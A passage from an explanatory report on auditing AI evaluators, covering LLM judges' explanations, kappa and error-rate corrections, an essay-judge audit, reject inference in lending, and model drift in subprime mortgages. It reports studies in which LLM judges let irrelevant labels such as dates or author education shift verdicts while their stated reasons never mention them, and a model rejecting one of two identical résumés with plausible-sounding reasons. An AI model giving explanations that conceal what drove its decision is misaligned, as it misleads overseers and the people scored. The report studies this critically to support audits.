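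Deleting the sentences with the highest Shapley values usually changed the score more than deleting those the LLMs had listed. The trained models might have been more sensitive to any deletion, so the researchers also tried each list on the other kind of model. Deleting the Shapley sentences still changed the LLMs' scores, while deleting the LLMs' sentences had a limited and inconsistent effect on the trained models' scores. However, the LLMs listed their sentences and gave their scores in separate requests. The test therefore shows that they were poor at identifying influential sentences, but not that the reasons they would have written alongside a score were false.

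### The reasons LLM judges write

An LLM judge can explain its score in ordinary language with very little extra computation. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the score.

Researchers can check an AI evaluator's stated reasons by adding irrelevant information to the prompt and seeing whether it changes the verdict and whether the reasons mention it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 questions with two answers each and asked it to choose the better answer and briefly explain why. They added a made-up date to each answer. When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of pairs. When they swapped only the dates, it chose the first in 42%. Its explanations cited qualities of the content and never mentioned the dates.

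A judge might legitimately prefer the newer of two factual answers, since the older one could be out of date, but its explanation should then mention the date. The date is less obviously relevant to a short story. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The table shows their results for 100 pairs of stories, labelled either by date or by whether the author was "educated" or "uneducated". The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped.

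| Judge | Shift towards the newer date | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift towards the educated author | Reasons mentioning education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |

These percentages shouldn't be compared with 100%, because a label that didn't affect a verdict doesn't belong in the reasons for it. But a shift of 71 points means that Claude 3 Haiku changed its choice in at least 71 of the 100 pairs. If its explanations were accurate, most of them would have mentioned the date, but none did.

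The judges mentioned labels more often when they compared factual answers. In those comparisons, Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, and the date shifted its choices by 32 points, so the reasons would have alerted a reader to the label's influence. But Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons when that label shifted its choices by only 3 points. A reader therefore can't tell whether a label influenced a verdict just from whether the judge mentioned it.

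The prompt asked for a brief explanation, which may have led judges to leave things out. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a buyer would need to repeat the test to find out.

#### Writing the evidence down first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make the reasons come before the verdict. They had five small open models judge pairs of summaries. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither was really better. Each judge first saw false labels stating whether an LLM or an older program had written each summary, and then saw the true labels. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases.

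In the alternative procedure, the judges first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations as evidence. They couldn't change the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them alone. With this procedure, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

Part of the improvement comes from ties. Without labels, judges using locked notes called 82% to 94% of pairs a tie, while judges that answered directly almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few preferences for a label to reverse. The procedure would be more convincing if it also gave stable verdicts when one summary was clearly better.

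Simply telling a judge to reason under the four headings didn't help. When the researchers padded one summary with repetition, judges using the headings moved 9 to 14 points towards it. Judges giving direct verdicts moved 4 to 11 points, and those with locked notes moved at most 2. The headings seem to have given the judges more places to reward the padding, for example by counting it as greater completeness.

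Giving reasons can improve a judge's scores even if the reasons don't accurately describe how it reached them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which writing out reasons brought judges' scores closer to human ones. None of those studies tested whether the reasons matched what produced the score, and those that assessed the reasons looked at whether they were coherent or stable.

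### How a plausible reason can hide a mistake

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that the better models' reasons for essay scores closely resembled those of human raters. This resemblance could make wrong scores harder to find.

Suppose a judge grades 100 essays and gets 10 wrong. A teacher has time to recheck 20 and picks the ones with the least convincing reasons. If the judge tends to write poor reasons for wrong grades, those 20 might include eight of the mistakes. If its reasons are equally convincing whether the grade is right or wrong, they will include about two, the same as a random pick. She may also recheck fewer essays than if she saw only the grades, because the explanations reassure her. When she does recheck an essay for which the judge praised the evidence in the second paragraph, she may check that paragraph and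 miss an error in the fourth.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives a hiring example in which Claude Sonnet 4 received the same résumé twice, with a different name and pronoun each time. It accepted one candidate and rejected the other, and wrote plausible reasons for both decisions. A recruiter who read either decision alone would have had no reason to question it. One pair can't show that the name caused the difference, since a model may also give different answers to an identical prompt. An auditor would need to test many pairs, and also submit some résumés twice under the same name to see how often the decision changes by chance.

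People may not question a recommendation much in any case. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased. The experiment didn't test whether written reasons would make people more or less likely to follow biased recommendations.

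### What a reason is for

Reason codes, Shapley values and judges' explanations can all be useful without fully explaining the model. How accurate they need to be, and what access a checker needs, depend on whether the goal is to contest a result, find a fault or predict how the model will do on new cases.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| The result, the stated reasons and the recorded facts | Checking the reasons against the person's file or work |
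| Repeated queries to a fixed version of the model | Swapping names and labels, deleting sentences, estimating Shapley values |
| Development records and test data | Finding out where the test cases came from and how many versions the developer tried |
| The model's weights | Examining and altering its internal calculations |

#### Contesting a result

The simplest ground for an appeal is a wrong fact. If a notice cites a missed payment but the borrower paid on time, she can send proof. The notice need not state exactly how much the payment counted, as long as the model really used it and she can see what the lender recorded. Likewise, if the judge writes that a pupil's report lacks units when it includes them, she can point to them. But if that reason was only a rationalisation, correcting it may not change her grade.

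Other people accept the facts and want to know what they could change. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows that a true reason may not be enough to tell them. In one test case, a family applying for American public housing had assets above the limit and a home suitable to live in, either of which was enough for refusal. The language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing authority would refuse it because of the home.

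Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance and student aid. The rules were exact, so a program could check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the refusal. Some refusals had several possible grounds. Of the explanations for these that fully stated at least one true reason, 37% left out facts that would have to change to reverse the refusal. The best commercial models cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of these refusals, but in only 84% on average when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every reason helped most of the weaker models considerably.

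A second model can check an opaque model's reasons if asked the right question. When Arunkumar V asked GPT-6 Luna whether the reasons were correct, its ratings hardly separated useful explanations from useless ones (an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing). When he asked whether acting on them would work, the AUC was 0.97. A weaker judge reached only 0.67 on the second question, and exact rules were needed to reveal the difference. Without such rules, it is harder to know whether to trust the judge. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a lawyer's assessment of explanations for predicted court outcomes. Agreement was at best fair, and the sample of 30 documents was too small to make even that result reliable.

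Someone contesting a result therefore needs the stated reasons, the recorded facts, and either the rules or a way to have the case rescored with one fact changed. Secret rules make explanations both harder to check and worse. Gemma 4 31B cited enough facts in 97% of cases when it had the rules in its prompt and in 58% when it didn't.

#### Finding a fault

Post-hoc explanations, which are produced after the model has given its output, are most useful to auditors, who can treat them as leads to test. If a Shapley value suggests that an X-ray model relies on the word "portable", an auditor can cover the word and see whether the diagnosis changes. A false explanation wastes some of the auditor's time, but a refused loan applicant might spend months acting on one.

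Many of these tests need only repeated queries. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) submitted pairs of résumés that differed only in the name, and found racial bias without relying on the models' own reasons. The direction of the bias differed between generations of models, so the auditor has to know which version she is testing. She also needs the seller to allow the queries. Anyone can buy access to a commercial language model, but a rejected applicant usually can't send 1,000 invented résumés to an employer's screening software.

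Some tests require access to a model's weights. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) examined 25 open-weight models used to score essays. It probed them, looking for information in their internal calculations, and steered them, altering those calculations to see how the output changed. An outside auditor can't run these tests on a commercial judge unless its owner cooperates.

Finding the features behind a fault doesn't always show how to fix it. Blattner and colleagues removed a few features to which tools had attributed differences between racial and other groups. This didn't make the credit models significantly fairer, and it made them much less accurate. Automated searches for models that balanced fairness and accuracy did better.

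#### Predicting performance on new cases

Explanations are weakest as evidence that a model will generalise. A strange reason, such as the word "portable", is grounds for doubt, but the later failure of X2 showed that sensible reasons are little assurance.

Some of the tools Blattner and colleagues tested could identify the features behind much of the change in a model's predictions and accuracy in a later period. This would help a lender find out why a model had become less accurate. But the researchers already had the later data, so the tools explained a past change rather than forecasting one.

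To judge how a model will do on new cases, an auditor needs to run it on cases its developer hasn't seen, and she should choose them herself so that the developer can't pick easy ones. If she has to rely on the developer's own test, she needs the development records to check for leakage and search bias. She can do all this without the model's weights or any explanation of its outputs, as long as she has the correct answers to the test cases.

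## Is there an outcome to check the evaluator against?

An auditor who tests a default model can get the correct answers from a lender's accounts, which show who stopped paying and when. Lenders keep these records anyway because they need to know what they are owed. The dates let the auditor confirm that the prediction came first. The outcome is also largely independent of the model, since a borrower who stops paying has defaulted even if the model gave them an excellent score. But if banks stop lending to a firm because of its low score, the score may help cause the bankruptcy it predicted.

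In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues call this kind of evidence predictive validity, meaning that a score predicts something relevant and observable. Early studies of LLM judges mostly relied on convergent validity instead, checking whether a judge's scores correlated with an existing measure, usually human ratings. That is weaker evidence because the human ratings may be wrong too.

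### What lenders never see

Default can be defined in different ways. The Tunisian bank counted firms as in default if they paid more than three months late. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses data from the American online lender LendingClub, counts loans that the lender wrote off or classed as in default. A borrower who pays four months late and then repays in full has defaulted under the first definition but not the second. Defaults, like bankruptcies, can also be too rare to test a model well.

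A more serious gap is that lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Estimating this is called reject inference. In 2012, according to *Hidden Tails*, LendingClub received 390,644 applications and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The other 337,277 applications have no repayment outcome. They include all 180,903 from people with credit scores below 660, so the data contain no evidence about whether anyone in that range would have repaid.

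A model tested only on accepted applicants can therefore look much better than it is. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender, so they knew whether each applicant would default. The estimated default rate among the people a scorecard chose was about 1.4% when it was tested on previously accepted applicants and 21% when it was tested on a representative sample.

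They also had data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo accepted normally. The size of this gap is doubtful. The data contain 39,579 normal acceptances and 18,047 refusals, so even if every refused applicant had fallen behind, the overall rate would have been only 58%. Many refusals may be missing, since the paper puts Monedo's past acceptance rates at 20% to 40%.

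Kozodoi and colleagues propose randomly drawing a provisional outcome for each refused applicant, based on the risk an existing scorecard assigns. The lender calculates the new model's accuracy on all applicants, repeats the draw many times and averages the results. When they tested this against Monedo's random sample, the typical error in the estimated AUC was 0.01, compared with 0.12 when they ignored refused applicants. Using refused applicants to build a better model helped less, and they describe its potential as modest.

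Other researchers look for a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no direct part in the lender's decision. Any remaining link between it and acceptance must then run through repayment, which reveals something about the refused applicants. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. An earlier study, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the applicant's current address. The bank had hardly considered this number, but it barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a standard of 10. Only the credit bureau score met that standard, and the bank had relied on it heavily. Bücker argues that this problem is hard to avoid, because a lender that wants to be repaid will use whatever predicts repayment.

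Hiring tools have the same problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring and credit repayment as examples, along with medical tests that doctors order for only some patients. In the company records used in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), only interviewed applicants have interview outcomes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), an audit of recommendations from the screening company pymetrics, could not establish whether the applicants it rejected everywhere would have been good at the jobs. Employers and lenders can count how many of the applicants they accepted turned out badly, but they can't count the good applicants they rejected, which are the errors that rejected applicants care about.

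### Agreement between a judge and human markers

Essays and summaries usually have no later outcome like default, so researchers compare the AI evaluator with people instead. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but two markers can agree often by luck, especially if both pass nearly everyone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

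Suppose a panel of teachers passes 100 of 200 essays. An AI evaluator passes 90 of those 100 and 30 of the other 100, so it agrees with the panel on 160 essays, or 80%. The panel passes half the essays and the evaluator passes 60%, so they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, or 50%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, can be much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations for which people had chosen the better answers. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge, and 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies, but in one study with 80% agreement, kappa was only 0.59.

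Kappa also changes with the mix of cases (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025). If 95% of essays deserved to pass and the evaluator in the example kept the same error rates, raw agreement would rise to 89% and kappa would fall to 0.34. A school comparing two evaluators should therefore test them on the same essays or compare their two error rates.

On a scale with several marks, plain kappa treats a near miss as no better than a wild error. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more:

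weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty if the marks were paired at random).

The penalty is usually the squared difference between two marks. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses the unsquared difference. Both are meant to penalize an opposite verdict more than an adjacent one.

These statistics can differ widely for the same judge. Suppose teachers give equal numbers of essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 marks, and an AI judge gives every essay one mark less. The correlation between their marks is 1. The squared difference is always 1, and would average 3.5 if the marks were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 0.71. Plain kappa is −0.23, because the judge and the teachers never give the same mark. If the pass mark is 4, the judge fails half the pupils whom the teachers would pass, which a school couldn't tell from the correlation alone.

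Even a judge that matched human ratings perfectly would reproduce their faults. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers had used SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies gave LLM judges different definitions of fluency, or none, and asked for scores on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, often for one summary at a time. A low correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings might then mean that the judge is poor, or only that it was given a different task.

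### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested LLM judges the way examination boards test human markers. These tests check for severity, a tendency to mark too low or too high, and halo, where an overall impression or one striking trait affects all the scores. They also check whether a marker gives the same essay the same score twice.

Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. They gave up to 200 points for each of five skills, for a total out of 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. Each model marked each essay it was given at least three times. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the scores, although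 the evidence for the plan's date comes from Sunkavalli's own records. The study made more than 110,000 model calls, which cost about $460 in total.

#### Severity

On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge scored on average 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a range of 219 points. The table shows six of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
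|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of all twelve judges, so a school that chose by correlation would have picked one of the harshest. Weighted kappa helps a little, but it hardly separates Opus 4.6 from Sonnet 4.5, whose average was 91 points higher.

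The human scores came from websites where pupils submit practice essays, and nobody knows how many people marked each one, so it is unclear which judge had the right standard. The 219-point spread doesn't depend on the human scores, however. On the English essays, the highest and lowest of the eleven judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the available marks, depending on the set, while the two trained raters differed by 1% or less. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with the gap between two people exaggerates the contrast, but a fairer measure of spread still put the judges' variation at 8 to 15 times that of the trained raters.

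Adding a fixed number of points may not fully correct a harsh judge. On the Brazilian essays, the judges on average gave the weakest fifth 62 points too many and the strongest fifth 216 too few. Part of this is an artefact, since some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person marked them too low. Sunkavalli therefore used one trained rater's scores to sort the English essays and the other's to measure the judges' errors. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the fourth.

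The consequences are largest when a score decides whether an essay passes. With a pass mark of 600 points, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays, taking the human scores as correct. After an adjustment for its average severity, based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so more than a quarter of the results were still wrong.

#### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between a judge's scores for different skills, after allowing for the quality of the essay and the judge's severity. In the planned comparison, the average correlation was 0.26 for the judges on the Brazilian essays and 0.15 for the trained people on two sets of English essays, which suggested that the judges had more halo.

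But the comparison mixed different essays, languages and skills. In a follow-up, the judges scored the same traits on the same English essays as the people had, and the result reversed. The judges' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.59 for people. The human figures had also risen sharply merely because they were recalculated alongside the judges' scores, so neither comparison settles whether judges or people have more halo. In a separate test, asking six cheaper judges to score each skill in its own request roughly halved the median halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

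#### Reliability and version changes

The judges were consistent with themselves. On a repeatability index from 0 to 1, nine reached 0.80 with a single marking and the other three needed two. But averaging repeated scores didn't bring them close to human accuracy. The best judge's typical error was smaller than the typical difference between the two trained people on only one of the four sets of English essays. On another set, it was nearly twice as large (3.54 marks against 1.88).

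In all five comparisons between an older model and its replacement, severity changed by between 19 and 133 points, so a school would need to check again after an update. Weighted kappa also changed in four of the five, although Sunkavalli had predicted that correlation-style statistics would miss such changes.

A prediction about choosing judges also failed, because correcting for severity changed their ranking by weighted kappa no more than random corrections would have. The audit used only one cloud platform. It also allowed the judges only short answers, so it doesn't show how they would mark after reasoning at length. The judges' ranking by severity in English also changed considerably when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric.

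### A lenient judge and a Polish exam

Most of these essay judges were too harsh, but an LLM judge can also be far too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the exam that lawyers take to join Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment. The official committee marked the models' drafts out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same drafts, using criteria from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

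| Model that wrote the draft | Legal provisions (out of 30): committee / GPT-4o | Language (out of 10): committee / GPT-4o | Total (out of 100): committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three models that the committee failed. Subtracting about 60 points from each of GPT-4o's totals would bring the average close to the committee's, but Bielik's draft would still be only three points behind GPT-4.1's, compared with 29 points in the committee's scores. GPT-4o also ranked Claude first.

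GPT-4o's marks were closest to the committee's on language for the better drafts and furthest apart on the law. The committee found citations of nonexistent provisions and irrelevant precedents, and admitted that some of the drafts had looked professional at first glance. That fits a halo effect, in which fluent legal prose raised GPT-4o's marks for legal reasoning. But GPT-4o gave high marks for nearly everything, so the study can't separate a halo effect from general leniency.

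Three drafts and one judge are a small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made it stricter, although its members denied this. Such bias would hardly explain the marks lost for citing laws that don't exist, since anyone can check whether a law exists in the statute book.

### When the scoring rule decides who wins

A correct answer on file doesn't remove the problem if the answer is in words, because someone still has to decide which other wordings count as correct. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) asked twelve language models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and scored the same answers in different ways.

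One rule used a program to compare each answer's words and numbers with an expert's. The other used an LLM judge, the small model phi4-mini, to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing. Both rules used the program for yes-or-no questions. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, and only one model kept the same rank. With only twelve models, the negative correlation could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the rules rank models in opposite orders, but there was no sign that they agreed.

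Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked tenth under the program, with 76.1%, and first under the judge, with 94.8%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill ranked last under the program and tied for seventh under the judge. Pall then tried a combined rule that accepted an answer if either the program or the judge did. A tester might apply the same rule by asking a judge to review only the answers that the program marked wrong. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1-Distill tied for first, because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that the program had marked wrong and could not reject any that the program had marked right.

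The judge, phi4-mini, also makes mistakes, so its disagreements with the program don't necessarily mean the program was too strict. On 874 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had also judged, the two judges gave the same verdict only 80% of the time. Which score to use depends on how people will use the answers. If the answers go into software that accepts only a fixed format, the program's score is more useful. The models that wrote the answers also had different length limits, which may have affected the comparison.

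### Correcting an evaluator's average

A school can correct an evaluator's overall pass rate if it knows how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake. Suppose the evaluator from the kappa example marks 1,000 new essays and passes 60% of them. In the panel's test, it passed 90% of deserving essays (its sensitivity) and failed 70% of undeserving ones (its specificity).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) briefly derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let θ be the share of essays that deserve to pass, p the share that the evaluator passes, q₁ its sensitivity and q₀ its specificity.

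1. The evaluator's passes come from deserving essays that it passes correctly and undeserving ones that it passes by mistake, so p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).
2. Solving for θ gives θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).
3. Here, θ = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

The true pass rate is therefore about 50%, ten points below the evaluator's. The next table shows what this implies for the 1,000 essays.

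| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves to pass | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Deserves to fail | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| **Total** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |

A quarter of the passes are undeserved, and 50 pupils fail who should have passed. The correction fixes the average but doesn't identify the 200 pupils who got the wrong result. A head teacher can use the corrected 50% to judge whether the school is improving, but a pupil who failed learns only that about one in eight fails is wrong.

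An average can be right even when many of the grades are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error rates in an example and shows that the evaluator overstates the pass rate when fewer than 75% of essays deserve to pass, and understates it when more do. At exactly 75%, the evaluator would wrongly fail 75 pupils in 1,000 and wrongly pass another 75, so its pass rate would need no correction.

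#### How precise is the 50%?

The panel tested the evaluator on only 200 essays, so its error rates are uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the share of deserving essays it passes runs from about 83% to 94%. For undeserving essays, the interval is about 22% to 40%. Lee and colleagues combine this uncertainty with the ordinary sampling error in the pass rate:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

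Here n is the number of new essays, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of undeserving and deserving essays that the panel marked. With n = 1,000 and m₀ = m₁ = 100, the variance is 0.00275. Multiplying its square root, 0.052, by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 percentage points, so the true pass rate is probably between 40% and 60%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend barely changes this range. The same method gives a range of roughly 13% to 37% for the share of undeserved passes.

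Without the correction, the school would report 60% with a margin of three points. That seems far more precise, but it measures the share of essays the evaluator passes rather than the share that deserve to pass. Running the evaluator on 100,000 essays instead of 1,000 would narrow the corrected margin only from 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the panel's small sample. Having the panel mark 800 essays instead of 200 would narrow it to about 7.

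#### When the correction fails

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how well the evaluator tells deserving essays from undeserving ones. It is 0.6 in the example. If an evaluator passed 60% of deserving essays and 50% of undeserving ones, the denominator would be 0.1. An error of one percentage point in its measured pass rate would then move the corrected rate by ten points.

The correction also assumes that the error rates from the panel's test apply to the new essays. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they may not. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, this measure of quality was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using error rates measured on one model's answers to correct another model's score can reverse a comparison. This happened in one of Fiedler's tests, and the confidence interval excluded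 the right answer.

Suppose a second school uses the same evaluator, but its pupils write in a plainer style that the evaluator marks more harshly. There, the evaluator passes only 80% of the deserving essays and 20% of the undeserving ones. If 55% of the essays deserve to pass, the evaluator passes 53%. Correcting this with the first school's error rates gives an estimate of 38%. The second school is five points better than the first, but it appears seven points worse before the correction and 12 points worse after it. Each school therefore needs some panel-marked essays of its own.

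All these calculations treat the panel's marks as correct. If the panel is too harsh, the corrected pass rate will be too low.

### Outcomes that someone could collect later

Some evaluators could be tested against later events, though few are. According to *Decision Traces* (2026), hiring tools typically analyse résumés or video interviews without connecting them to how people later perform. An employer could check whether higher-scoring hires do better by comparing each hire's screening score with their later sales or how long they stay. Hiding the scores from managers who rate performance would also help, since the scores could influence their ratings.

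The employer could learn about the people its software rejects by interviewing a random few of them and hiring the good ones. This is equivalent to Monedo's random loans, and probably cheaper, because interviewing an unsuitable applicant takes a few hours, while a bad loan can lose most of the money lent. If these applicants did as well as the ones the software had chosen, the employer would have good reason to doubt the software.

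The obvious outcome to check essay grades against is the pupil's later marks in the same subject. If an evaluator's grades predicted those marks better than teachers' grades did, that would be evidence that it measures something lasting about the pupil's writing. It wouldn't settle where the pass mark should be, because adding 189 points to all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would remove its average severity without changing their correlation with any later outcome. It also wouldn't show whether a particular essay deserved its grade, since good writers sometimes write poor essays.

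The grade may also change the outcome. If a school gives extra lessons to pupils with low grades and they then do well, the low grades will look like mistakes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes this problem in child welfare, where an investigation can bring a family help that prevents further harm. A model trained on the recorded outcomes may rate similar families as low-risk and recommend against investigating them. The paper recommends using only cases that didn't receive the intervention, which works if the recorded facts capture the relevant differences between the families. A school could compare pupils with similar records who got no extra lessons.

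The choice of outcome matters too. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs well. But at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because spending didn't reflect the two groups' needs equally. An employer that judged its screening software by how long new hires stay could make a similar mistake if some groups leave sooner because their managers treat them badly.

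Appeals provide evidence sooner, but it is one-sided. In the worked example, some of the 50 pupils who wrongly failed might appeal, but the 150 who wrongly passed have no reason to. A school that relied on appeals would conclude that its evaluator was too harsh, when it passes too many essays. The Texas rescoring figures have a similar limitation. If teachers re-marked a random sample without seeing the computer's grades, they would catch errors in both directions, at least by their own standard.

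## What happens when the model or the people it scores change?

A school can learn how accurate its evaluator was on one year's essays by having teachers re-mark a random sample. By the next year the pupils may write differently, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Drift is any such change after testing, whether in the model, in the cases or in how the cases relate to the outcome. Lenders have dealt with drift for decades, and being able to read a model's weights hasn't protected them from it.

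### A simple model of subprime mortgages

In the late 1990s, American lenders kept most of their subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records). By 2006 they were selling almost 85% of them to investors. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this changed who got a loan. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to find out things that aren't in the file, such as how secure the borrower's job is or whether she has large expenses coming up (both examples are from the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis*). Investors couldn't verify this "soft information", so a lender that planned to sell the loan gained little by collecting it.

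Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same loan, and 20 of them would default. A lender that interviews them all spots 15 of the 20 and refuses them. It makes 85 loans, of which five (6%) default. A lender that skips the interviews makes 100 loans, and 20% default. A model fitted to the first lender's records would predict a 6% default rate for both lenders.

Rajan and his co-authors fitted a logit model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000, using the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate and a few features of the contract. The model had separate weights for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets and those who hadn't. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and predicted how many of the loans issued from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

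The model predicted too few defaults in every year. It predicted that about 6.1% of the loans issued in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. The table shows how far the actual default rate exceeded the prediction in the two worst years, for the fixed model and for two versions refitted on the loans from all earlier years.

| Loans issued in | Fixed model | Refitted | Refitted, with later house prices |
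|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

The model in the last column also uses what happened to house prices in the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. Falling prices explain a good part of the error, but not all of it. The middle column also makes refitting look more accurate than it could have been at the time, because the 2006 version was fitted to loans issued in 2005, whose two-year outcomes nobody knew until 2007.

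Several other results fit the argument about incentives. The same kind of model's average error was close to zero on poorly documented loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before selling loans became the norm. From 2003, its errors were larger for poorly documented borrowers, about whom soft information matters most. Interest rates also came to depend much more on recorded information, with credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explaining about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. But the data tracked the growth of loan sales only across the whole market, not by lender, so other changes in the same years could have contributed.

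For poorly documented loans, borrowing more of the home's value slightly *lowered* the risk the formula predicted, which makes little economic sense. Rajan and colleagues suggest that lenders had screened these borrowers especially carefully. Someone who questioned this result in 2000 might have realised that the model depended on screening it didn't record, but they could not have worked out from the formula when that screening would stop.

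### Failure without the boom in loan sales

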